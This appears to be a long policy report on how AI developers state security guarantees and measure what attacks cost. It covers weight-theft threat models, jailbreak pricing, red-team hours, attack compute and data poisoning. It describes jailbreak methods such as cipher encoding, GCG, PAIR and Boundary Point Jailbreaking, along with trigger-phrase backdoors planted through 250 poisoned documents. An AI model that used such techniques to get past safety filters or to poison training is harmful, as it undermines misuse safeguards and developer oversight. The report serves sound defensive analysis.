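Google DeepMind has referred to RAND's levels instead of listing attackers. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended security in line with SL2 for models that passed its thresholds for help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons, and SL4 for models that could automate AI research. Under RAND's definitions, SL2 leaves out insiders and determined criminal syndicates. Anthropic's 2025 policy did cover organised crime for models that posed a similar danger from biological weapons.

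OpenAI has said less about attackers. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework sets a security standard for models with High capability by listing controls, such as layered defences, restricted access and outside audits. It leaves the standard for the next level, Critical, to a later update. An auditor can confirm that the listed controls exist, as with the checklist for industrial plants, but a buyer can't tell from the list whether OpenAI expected them to stop a criminal gang, a state or neither.

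| Text | Attackers covered | Attackers excluded | Kind of claim about weights | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 (2025) | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees without access to the weights, untargeted state programmes | States that target Anthropic, about ten groups with similar means, insiders with access | Prevention, for "most attackers" | Anthropic's leaders, after independent testing and audits |
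| Anthropic (July 2026) | From small teams up to top-tier states, depending on the model, as industry recommendations | No list | An expectation or a plan, without guarantees | Anthropic's leaders; outside reviewers for some reports |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Those in RAND's SL2 to SL4, depending on the model | By implication, top-priority state operations | Recommended levels of prevention | Google's own governance bodies |
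| OpenAI (April 2025) | No classes named | No classes named | A list of controls | OpenAI's leaders, advised by an internal safety group; outside security auditors |

The last column matters because outsiders can't test a company's defences without permission. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for independent experts to validate the company's threat model and attack its systems, but those experts reported to management. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months. An outside reviewer must examine a report if it covers models that can automate AI research and its public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic, sees a nearly complete version and can publish disagreements.

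That is a stronger check than an audit only managers see, but it applies automatically only in those cases. In other cases, Anthropic's oversight trust can request a review. In a separate yearly review, an outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. This review expressly doesn't judge the results, so Anthropic could pass it in a year when somebody stole its weights.

### The EU's security goal

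Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, signatories that develop the most capable models must set a "security goal" specifying the threat actors their security measures are meant to protect against, including non-state outsiders, insiders and any other attackers they expect. The goal must take account of their models' current and expected capabilities. Signatories must then put in place measures that meet it.

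The code is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025, and Meta declined. Signing is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of models that pose systemic risk to provide an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A developer that doesn't sign has to show compliance by other means. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the European Commission can enforce this requirement from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

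A regulator could therefore act fairly easily against a signatory that set no goal, left out insiders or ignored its own goal, but would find it harder to act against one that named criminals and insiders but not foreign intelligence agencies. The regulator would have to argue that the developer should have expected such agencies, given what its models can do, or that its security was inadequate under the Act. RAND's experts disagreed about what would stop a state at all, so both sides could probably find credible witnesses. The code usefully makes developers choose which attackers to plan for, but it doesn't specify how capable those attackers must be.

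### The dispute over top-tier states

Defenders of leaving out the strongest state attackers can point to RAND's judgement that SL5 was out of reach in 2024 and to the unanswered questions in the 2026 draft. A developer that promised to stop these attackers today would be promising something nobody has shown how to do. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research group, makes a similar argument about Anthropic's 2026 rewrite as a whole. It prefers honesty about constraints to commitments a company won't keep. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and notes that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

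Anthropic gave a different reason for its exclusions in 2025, writing that further testing should confirm that the model wouldn't meaningfully increase the excluded attackers' ability to do harm. As a reason for leaving out states, this is weakest for the models whose theft would do the most harm. A state with its own weapons laboratories may have little use for a model that teaches beginners, but it could gain a great deal from one that automates AI research. Thiergart and colleagues argue that states have strong incentives to acquire such models or keep them from rivals.

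Even for a weaker model, the risk of theft depends on more than what the thief would gain. A state that stole the weights could pass them on or lose them, and a criminal who couldn't have stolen them from Anthropic could then use them.

Critics can also point out that protection against states takes time to build. A company can't add shielded buildings or new chip security features within a month of discovering that a foreign intelligence agency is interested in its model. The SL5 Task Force therefore wants companies to prepare now, so that they could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. A developer that waits to plan for states until a model clearly warrants it may have no good options left.

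Anthropic argued in 2026 that one careful company can't solve the problem of protecting against states alone. If it paused to build such defences while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protection would set the pace of AI development. RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that reduce productivity the most, so the loss is real. But Anthropic's argument is about whether to go ahead without protection against states, and it gives a customer or regulator no reason to think the weights are safe from them.

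A developer can defensibly leave states out of the attackers it plans for if it names them, gives the reason and says when that reason will stop applying. Anthropic's 2025 policy did all three. It would have required at least ASL-4 for a model that could dramatically speed up AI development. ASL-4 was meant to protect against theft by states, although Anthropic hadn't yet worked out the details. The 2026 policy keeps a similar threshold but makes the protection a recommendation to the industry, and Anthropic is candid that it can't guarantee safety at that point on its own. The change leaves the most valuable models without a firm promise of protection against the attackers most likely to want them.

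A developer that can't promise to keep state attackers out could still promise to detect a theft within a stated time, or to limit how much of the model can be stolen before then. Neither of Anthropic's two policies gives a figure for detection time or for how much could be stolen.

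## Measure what a successful attack costs

A developer that can't guarantee an attack will fail may still be able to say what a successful one would cost, but the figure depends on which expenses are counted. Suppose an expert spends 10 hours finding a jailbreak and sends the model 2,000 requests at 2 cents each. A tester would report a cost of $40 if they counted only the fees, or $1,040 if they also counted the expert's time at $100 an hour. If the expert then sells the jailbreak for $20, the next attacker pays less than either figure.

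| Unit | What testers count | What the number leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Expert hours | Time until a skilled person succeeds | How skilled the person is, and how much of the work software did |
| Dollars | Usually the fees for using the model | Labour, building the tools, replacing banned accounts |
| Computing | Arithmetic done by every model the attack uses | Labour, and whether the attacker can get the necessary access |
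| Poisoned documents | Doctored texts in the training data | How hard it is to get them in |

### A price in dollars

FAR.AI's leaderboard gives the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) explains how this cost was calculated from tests in June and July 2026. The 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided combinations mentioned earlier draw on 67 techniques, such as giving the model a persona or encoding the request. More than 100 million combinations are possible, and one experienced red-teamer chose the 500 expert-guided ones.

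The researchers tried each combination on requests in five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, they began with eight requests per field. A combination that worked on at least half of them went on to 24 new requests, and one that again worked on at least half went on to the full set of 72. They called a combination universal in a field if it worked on at least 75% of the full set.

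The price is for an imaginary attacker who works in a similar way. This attacker takes the combinations in random order, tries each on eight requests and drops it if it works on fewer than four. Each survivor then gets a total of 103 attempts, enough to distinguish reliably between a jailbreak that works 75% of the time and one that works 85% of the time. The attacker stops at the first one that passes. In words, the cost is roughly

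price per attempt × candidates tried before success × attempts per candidate

with a correction for near-duplicates. In symbols, it is

cost = c × (n ÷ W) × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × R

Here c is the average price of an attempt, n is the number of candidates, and s is the share that pass the first trial. W is the number expected to pass both trials, which the researchers calculate by adding up each candidate's chance of passing both. R is the correction.

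In this invented example, an attempt costs 5 cents, 20 out of 1,000 candidates would pass both trials, and 10% pass the first. The attacker tries an average of 50 candidates and makes an average of 17.5 attempts on each, which costs about $44. If R is 2, the price is about $88. With the same R, an attacker who skipped the first trial and made 103 attempts on every candidate would pay $515.

R is 1 when the successful jailbreaks are all different and rises when many of them are variations on one idea. Timm and colleagues reason that a model with ten separate weaknesses is more exposed than a model with one weakness in ten forms. This makes sense for the vendor, since one fix may block all ten forms. But an attacker who draws at random from the same pool is as likely to hit a near-duplicate as any other working jailbreak, so the correction overstates the price for that attacker.

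These are the prices for the four main models:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

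These figures depend heavily on the attacker's method. Without the short first trial, a chemical jailbreak would cost $719 for Grok 4.5 and about $3,300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The trial makes the search roughly 5 to 11 times cheaper across the fields with a measured price. Timm and colleagues also varied their other settings, which changed the prices but not the ranking of the models.

The attacker's skill matters even more, and the price doesn't include it. Of the 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal in at least one field against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 500 combinations the red-teamer chose, 385 were universal in at least one field against Grok 4.5 and 231 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Someone choosing at random would try about 16 combinations for each success against Grok 4.5 and about 56 against Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the red-teamer needed about 1.3 and 2.2. The red-teamer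 would pay much less in fees, but would first need the experience to choose well.

The prices also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. Timm and colleagues say that for anyone without them, the figures are useful for comparing models but are not absolute prices. A vendor could reasonably say that its model cost three times as much to break as a competitor's in this test, but could not promise that a criminal would have to spend $307.

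### What "over $14,200" means

The formula doesn't work for a model with no universal jailbreaks, because W is then close to zero and the cost grows without limit. Timm and colleagues therefore set W to about 3, using the same rule that gives an upper limit on the success rate after a clean test. They say they are 95% confident that if a universal jailbreak exists, an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find it.

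The $14,200 figure marks the limit of the test. A measure of the safeguards' strength should vary between models, but this figure is the same in all 12 cells where the researchers found nothing, including biology for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, although each model has its own price per attempt. It is also the same for the attacker who skips the first trial, although by the formula that attacker should pay more than ten times as much. The figure therefore gives no reason to think that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are equally hard to break, or that Grok 4.5 matches them in biology.

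FAR.AI's statement that the cost of breaking these models varies "by over a hundredfold" depends on this limit. Among the table's prices for jailbreaks the researchers found, the highest is less than six times the lowest. The two pairs of models do differ, since one pair failed often and the other never did, but the test can't measure how large the difference is in dollars.

The figure is a lower limit only on the average cost. If that average were exactly $14,200, about one attacker in ten would get lucky in a random search and succeed after spending $1,500 or less. Since 1,000 clean tests can't rule out a rate of 0.3%, as many as 300,000 of the 100 million combinations could still be universal jailbreaks.

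The biology results have a further weakness. Timm and colleagues used language models to judge whether attacks had worked, and compared a sample of those judgments with human ones. In biology, the models missed 20 of the 60 successes that people had confirmed. If they missed a third of successes at random, a jailbreak that worked every time would score only 67% and wouldn't count as universal. The misses may be concentrated among weaker answers, in which case they would lower the best jailbreaks' scores by less.

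The researchers also excluded attacks that learn from the target's replies, because running them on so many combinations and requests would have cost too much. They acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models. In February 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

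According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI said it had blocked those attacks before release, so they don't contradict FAR.AI's later result. But a few hours of expert work would probably cost far less than $14,200. A vendor that quoted the $14,200 as the price of breaking its model would be treating the limit of one search strategy as a guarantee about all of them.

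### The Minimal Standard

Timm and colleagues use the same set of jailbreak techniques to define a Minimal Standard for safeguards. To meet it, a model's safeguards must prevent every known or easily found version of these jailbreaks from reliably getting usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues chose techniques that attackers can easily obtain and that several developers already know how to block.

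This makes the standard a minimum requirement. If a model fails, its developer hasn't fixed a weakness that competitors have, and a buyer has good reason to object. Passing means only that the model resists this set of attacks.

A vendor whose model passed could support a narrow prevention claim. The vendor might say that in July 2026 none of 1,500 combinations of mostly public techniques, sent without adapting to the model's replies, worked on 75% of the test requests in any of the five fields. To keep making the claim, the vendor would have to retest after each update to the model or the list of techniques. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks and defences improve.

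### Computing

If an attack succeeds against one model on the first attempt and against another on the tenth, its success rate within ten attempts is 100% for both. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risk Under Pressure* that testers should count the computing an attack uses, because some attempts use far more than others. A template attack wraps the request in a ready-made prompt and sends it once per attempt. GCG uses the model's weights to search for a string of characters that gets past its refusals, and each attempt runs the model on 128 possible strings.

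The researchers estimate that running a model with N parameters over L tokens (pieces of text) takes about 2NL operations. They add up the operations for the target model and for any other model that rewrites the prompts or judges the answers. They then plot a "risk-compute curve", which shows the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded against the average computing used per request. One summary of the curve is the computing at which the attack has succeeded on half of the requests, which they give in TFLOPs (trillions of operations).

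| Model | Template attack: success within 10 attempts | Template attack: computing to reach half | GCG: success within 10 attempts | GCG: computing to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 99% | 8 | 99% | 20 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 94% | 23 | 73% | 400 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 86% | 21 | 36% | Never reached |
| The same Qwen3 with extra safety training | 83% | 25 | 67% | 189 |

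The larger Qwen2.5 model takes 20 times as much compute to break as the smaller one with GCG, but less than three times as much with templates. An attacker who can choose will use templates, so breaking the larger model takes 23 TFLOPs rather than the 400 needed with GCG. A claim about the compute needed to break a model should be based on the working attack that needs the least, because making other attacks harder doesn't help while that one is still available.

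Which of two models resists attack better can also depend on how much the attacker spends. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3 with its safety-trained version using PAIR, an attack in which another language model rewrites the prompt after each reply. The original model resisted better when the attacker spent little, but the safety-trained version resisted better beyond a certain amount. After ten attempts, PAIR had succeeded on 75% of requests to the safety-trained version and 98% of requests to the original. A tester who stopped early would have recommended the wrong model against a persistent attacker.

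The safety-trained version did worse against GCG at every level of spending. The researchers attribute this to its safety training, which used attacks written in ordinary language and didn't cover the odd strings that GCG finds.

None of these attacks took much compute in absolute terms. Running GCG on 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on a single graphics card, about one to three minutes per request. Counting operations is therefore more useful for comparing defences than for claiming that an attack is infeasible for anyone. The models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and their weights were public. An outsider can't make the same calculation for a hosted model whose size the developer keeps secret.

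### Effort per success

A tester can also combine the attacker's effort with the success rate. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, train a model to look for signs of manipulation over a whole conversation before it answers. To measure how much this hinders attackers, they calculate

cost per successful jailbreak = average effort per request ÷ attack success rate

Suppose an attacker sends an average of 4 messages per request to an undefended model and succeeds on 80% of requests. Each success takes 5 messages on average. If a defence raises the average to 8 messages per request and lowers the success rate to 20%, each success takes 40 messages, eight times as many.

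The TRACE defence raised the cost per success by a factor of between 3.1 and 122, depending on which of seven attacks Miah and colleagues used. The largest increase was for an attack called ICON, whose success rate fell from 86.7% to 1.7%. The researchers tested 120 harmful requests, so 1.7% is two successes. A third success would have lowered the factor to about 81.

They also measured effort in messages for some attacks and in complete attempts or rounds of rewriting for others. The factors therefore show how much harder each attack became, but not which attack now takes the least effort. To state how much effort a successful attack takes, a vendor needs the figure for the easiest one.

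Dividing by the success rate also estimates some attackers' costs better than others'. It gives the average cost for an attacker who will accept any harmful answer from the model, but an attacker who wants one particular answer may get it on the first try or never.

### Hours of red-teaming

Anthropic's 2025 bug bounty shows how uncertain a count of hours can be. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that used classifiers to check a Claude model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic invited 405 people to break it and offered up to $15,000. To succeed, they had to find a single jailbreak that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

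The researchers estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. They calibrated the estimate on participants' own reports of their hours. The interval doesn't account for differences in skill. No participant got all ten questions answered in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused far more requests than later versions did.

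The 4,720 hours are the combined effort of many people, not the time one attacker would need. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four later systems that show how much these two numbers can differ. In the paper, a jailbreak is high-risk if it gets more than five of eight target questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives, and universal if it does this for all eight.

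| System | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty programme | Time to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on requests and answers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 4 | 27 hours on average for the four universal ones |
| One check that reads the answer together with the request | 2 in 226,000 | 1 | 100 hours for the universal one |
| A cheap check, then a stricter one for suspicious exchanges | 5 in 569,000 | None | 33 hours on average for the five |
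| Production version, which also reads the model's internal signals | 1 in 198,000 | None | 30 hours |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version and found one high-risk jailbreak, which took the person who found it 30 hours. A vendor could truthfully report 1,736 hours of work per high-risk jailbreak, which describes the combined time a group of attackers would spend for each success. But a promise that no attacker could find such a jailbreak in less than 40 hours would be false. Vendors have to specify whether a figure is the group's time per success or the minimum time for any one attacker.

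One success is also weak evidence for ranking the systems. If the production version were no better than the oldest system in the table, testers would find between three and four high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts on average. Assuming the attempts were independent, they would still find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The production version is probably better, but the counts don't establish by how much.

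Participants in a bounty programme may not be the best attackers. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, though they needed automated tools and considerable effort. A developer that reported only the bounty result would have overstated what its safeguards could withstand.

Two attackers who spend the same number of hours may also get help of very different quality. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that split up a request and disguise the answer. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, 49% under one attack and 32% under the other. The first attack is much more useful to someone who can't recognise a wrong answer, even if both took equally long to find.

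AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold increase in the expert time needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse between two models released six months apart. The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says the time rose from minutes to several hours. For example, if finding a jailbreak took 10 minutes on the earlier model, it would take just under seven hours on the later one.

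The improvement is large, but it doesn't extend to every model or kind of request. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI said his team needed about 10 minutes to jailbreak models for requests that developers had worked less hard to block. Some providers' latest models took around 30 minutes to jailbreak and others around five hours. AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

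In 2026 AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyber requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. The six hours therefore apply to the earlier safeguards, and nobody can tell from the test how long it would take to jailbreak the final version.

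The hours reported by AISI and Anthropic are hard to compare. AISI has specialists who do this work all the time, while the bounty's total may include hours from anyone, beginner or expert. The two also tested different systems against different sets of questions. A developer that reports hours should say who the testers were, what tools and access they had, and what they had to achieve.

### Poisoned documents

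An attacker can also interfere with a model before its developer releases it. In data poisoning, the attacker plants doctored documents in the model's training text. The aim is often a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a certain trigger phrase. Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where outsiders can change some of it.

Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. That would make larger models much harder to poison, because developers train them on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption by training 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data to teach a model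 to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

Contrary to what researchers had expected, the number of documents an attacker needed did not grow with the model's size. A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every size. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and 250 of them made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. If the attack had required 0.1% of the training text, an attacker would have needed about 7,000 documents for the smallest model and about 155,000 for the largest.

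The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Here the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Its success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the number of clean ones.

250 documents may not be enough to poison a leading model. The largest model in the experiment was far smaller than today's leading models, and producing gibberish is a simple kind of misbehaviour. When Souly and colleagues continued training a poisoned model on clean text, a backdoor that made it switch from English to German slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. An attacker who wants the backdoor to last through months of further training may need more documents or a better way of placing them.

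The count also leaves out the work of getting the documents into the training set, which may be the hardest part of the attack. Writing 250 documents costs very little. Souly and colleagues put the documents in the training set themselves, so their experiment doesn't measure how many a developer's filters would remove. If a filter removed 99 out of every 100, an attacker would have to publish about 25,000 documents to get 250 through. To make a claim about the cost of poisoning, a developer would have to measure that removal rate, since training on more clean text did not raise the attacker's cost in these experiments.

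## Decide whether the cost is high enough

A vendor that knows how much effort a successful attack takes still has to show that the attacker won't make that effort. Thirty hours of skilled work may be more than a curious student will spend on a jailbreak, but it is trivial for an intelligence agency. The vendor can therefore use this measurement to support a security guarantee against the student, but not against the agency.

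Herley's profit condition can be used to decide whether the cost is high enough to deter attackers who want money. Some of the people who most worry AI developers want something else, such as help with a weapon, and the developer has to estimate how long they would keep trying. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could make this estimate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The paper's example is for a hypothetical assistant that, without safeguards, could help people cause large-scale harm.

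### From effort to yearly risk

The attacker in this safety case is a novice, defined as one person with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

The developer then estimates three curves. The first gives the share of novices who would keep trying for a given length of time, which Clymer and colleagues call willingness to pay. The second gives a novice's chance of success after that much time. The third relates the time spent evading the safeguards to the number of harmful requests the assistant has answered.

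A red team supplies the last curve. Its members work through requests that experts chose to represent the path to harm, and the developer grades each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's). The testers should be more skilled than novices on average and have at least as many resources, including money to buy jailbreaks. They shouldn't own shares in the developer, because a shareholder may profit from a launch. The developer measures the delay from account bans separately and adds it.

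The yearly risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year and D is the average damage from a success. The function f(t) describes how long novices persist, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds. The integral is therefore the average chance of success. The developer calculates R for a world without the assistant and again for a world with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the risk the assistant adds, which has to stay below a threshold set in advance.

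Safeguards lower the risk by delaying the novice:

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

A novice who makes Q requests a week to an unprotected assistant needs r/Q weeks to make r requests. Evading the safeguards adds E(r) weeks, so the novice reaches the same chance of success later, and many novices will have given up by then.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Twenty novices a year make an attempt, and each would send an unprotected assistant five requests per five-day week. Getting past the safeguards adds three working days per request, so a week's work takes four weeks. In 24 weeks, a novice gets only as far as they would have in six weeks with an unprotected assistant.

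| Novices give up after | Number of novices | Chance of success, no assistant | Unprotected assistant | Safeguarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 12 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 12 weeks | 6 | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| 24 weeks | 2 | 1% | 15% | 2% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.04 |

The unprotected assistant would add 0.70 successes a year. With safeguards, it would add 0.02, or one in 50 years. If the developer's threshold is 0.05 extra successes a year, it can release the assistant.

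Now suppose the attacker is a funded group that makes one attempt a year and works on it for 26 weeks. With its own specialists, it has a 10% chance of success without the assistant and 31% with an unprotected one. The group hires an expert who finds a universal jailbreak in two weeks. The safeguards cause no delay in the remaining 24 weeks, so the group has a 30% chance of success. The assistant therefore adds 0.20 successes a year, which is four times the threshold and ten times what it adds through all 20 novices. The safeguards remove only about 5% of the risk the assistant adds through the group, compared with 97% for the novices.

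The developer can still make its claim about novices, as long as it doesn't present it as a claim about everyone. The result for the group also depends on what the group could do without the assistant. If its chance of success were already 28%, the assistant would add only 0.02 successes a year. A developer could leave such a group out of its claim for that reason, but it would need evidence of what the group can already do.

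Most of these inputs come from expert judgement. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks that judgement into smaller parts. It asks experts how often a named type of attacker, using a language model of stated ability, would succeed at one step against a named target. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) likewise starts from the risk without AI and collects estimates from both people and language models.

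Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. In the worked example, all the remaining risk from novices comes from the two who persist for 24 weeks. If there were six such novices, the assistant would add 0.06 successes a year and miss the threshold. A developer would struggle to tell whether the real number is two or six.

### One person pays and others copy

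The example assumes that each novice has to find their own way past the safeguards. If somebody publishes a universal jailbreak that anyone can use, all 20 no longer have to spend three days on each request. Expected successes could then rise from 0.04 to 0.72 a year, the same as if the assistant had no safeguards.

The finder may also sell the jailbreak. A search that costs $15,000 is too expensive for most individuals, but 500 buyers could cover it by paying $30 each. The developer therefore has to compare a novice's budget with the price of a copy rather than with the cost of the search.

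The hypothetical developer in the safety case tries to find jailbreaks before novices can use them. It pays people who report them and buys them on black markets once the price falls to what a novice might spend. Every 24 hours it retrains the assistant and its filters on the jailbreaks it has found. The red team keeps looking for jailbreaks after launch, including on social media and black markets.

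The risk doesn't jump immediately when a jailbreak spreads, because attempts take time. Clymer and colleagues simulated novices who start at random times and all gain access to a universal jailbreak on the same day. In their illustrative run, the yearly risk passed the threshold three months later. The developer in their example promises to correct the problem within one month, by restricting access to the assistant if nothing else works.

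After a leak, the claim depends on how fast the developer responds. The three-month figure comes from example parameters, and a real developer would have to justify its own. If a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, a one-month response would be far too slow.

### The attacker goes to a weaker model

Clymer and colleagues assume that novices send the safeguarded assistant the same requests they would send an unprotected one, only more slowly. But someone facing three days of work per request may try another model.

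Suppose an older model with no filters gives novices a 1% chance of success after 12 weeks and 6% after 24 weeks. Together, the 20 novices would then average 0.18 successes a year with the older model, compared with 0.04 with the safeguarded assistant, so they have good reason to switch. If they do, the developer can truthfully say that its assistant adds almost nothing to the risk, but not that its safeguards reduced expected successes from 0.72 a year to 0.04, because the actual figure would be 0.18.

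An attacker who wants the contents of one particular mailbox can't get them from a different model, but may find an easier way into the mailbox. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who wants to change a patient's diagnosis. Secretly altering a scan to fool a diagnostic model takes much more effort than editing the patient's record, so the paper concludes that attackers will rarely bother with the scan. That helps the maker of the diagnostic model, but the patient is no safer until someone also protects the record.

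A vendor that promises to protect a person or an organisation from harm should therefore state the cost of the cheapest way to cause that harm. If it knows only the cost of breaking its own product, it should limit its promise to the product.

### The target is worth more to the attacker

A defender can also measure the cost correctly and misjudge what the attacker hopes to gain. In *Make the Adversary Spend More*, Cantelli-Forti, Marasco and colleagues (2026) write the attacker's expected benefit from continuing as

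U = p × q × V − C

Here p is the attacker's estimated chance of reaching the target, V is the target's value to the attacker, and C is the cost of the operation. The factor q, between 0 and 1, reflects how genuine and useful the attacker expects the stolen material to be. The attack remains attractive while U is positive.

A patent that cost its owner $1 million to develop may be worth much more to a competitor that already has the factories and customers to exploit it. Suppose p is 10% and q is 80%. A defender who values the patent at $1 million would calculate the attacker's expected gain as $80,000, and might think a $100,000 attack was too expensive for anyone. But if the patent is worth $5 million to the competitor, the expected gain is $400,000 and the attack is profitable.

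Cantelli-Forti and colleagues add that V may be effectively unlimited for an attacker driven by a mission. Raising the cost can't deter that attacker, though it may still delay the attack.

Deception can lower an attacker's expected gain as well as raise the cost of an attack. A honeypot, a decoy system set up for intruders to attack, uses up their time, makes them less sure of reaching the real target, and gives them reason to doubt what they find. If decoys lowered q from 80% to 15% in the patent example, the competitor's expected gain would fall to $75,000, less than the attack costs. But a decoy can only waste months of an intruder's time if the intruder believes in it, so the same decoy can't easily also make them doubt what they find.

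The researchers built a fake server that uses a language model to answer commands an ordinary honeypot program can't handle. They reduced the model's token use per session by about 63%, from roughly 13,100 to 4,900. They also had to stop some models from printing their reasoning, since a real server would never respond to a command with "The user wants to...".

The tests covered only the defender's side. They didn't measure what attackers spent, or whether a skilled intruder looking for signs of a decoy would find them. The results show that such a decoy can be cheap to run, but a vendor can't use them to claim that it makes attacks expensive until somebody measures the attacker's side too.

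### The jailbroken model answers as well as ever

For someone who jailbreaks a chat assistant, q depends partly on whether the answers are right. A developer might count on the jailbreak tax, the loss in answer quality that a jailbreak causes, to make a successful attack less useful. Two papers reach different conclusions about whether this tax is smaller for more capable models.

Nikolić and colleagues define it as

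tax = (accuracy without refusal training − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ accuracy without refusal training

and count only questions the jailbroken model answers. They found no smaller tax on larger models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that it shrank as models improved. All four of them work at Anthropic, whose models they tested.

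| | Nikolić and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 in three sizes, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6 |
| Jailbreaks | 8, representing the main published types | 28, mostly from experienced red-teamers |
| Questions | Mathematics and biosecurity | Five sets of science questions, mainly biology |
| Loss of accuracy | From almost nothing to 92%, depending on the jailbreak | On average, 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting |

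In the earlier paper, attacks such as PAIR, in which another model rewrites the request, reduced accuracy the most. Retraining the model to answer again hardly reduced it. The paper tested the refusals already built into Claude 3.5 Haiku by rewording mathematics problems to mention things like bombs and comparing the answers with those to similar problems about harmless subjects such as unicorns. The jailbroken model lost up to 26% of its accuracy.

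Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, because a real attacker would also adjust the wording. Nineteen of their 28 jailbreaks disguise the text with a cipher. Much of the improvement came from more capable models being able to read and answer disguised questions that Haiku 4.5 often failed to decode.

The choice of attacks may explain part of the disagreement. None of the later paper's 28 jailbreaks needs another model to write it, so that paper didn't retest the kind of attack that caused the largest losses in the earlier one. Those losses may persist on newer models. But both papers found jailbreaks that preserve the quality of the answers, and an attacker can choose one of those.

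The most worrying of the 28 jailbreaks is Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack. It reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2% at the highest thinking setting. In a separate test with 25 harmful biology prompts, it got past Anthropic's deployed filter 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. Versions of the attack that were better at getting past the filter did not make the answers worse. Most of the other jailbreaks no longer get past current filters.

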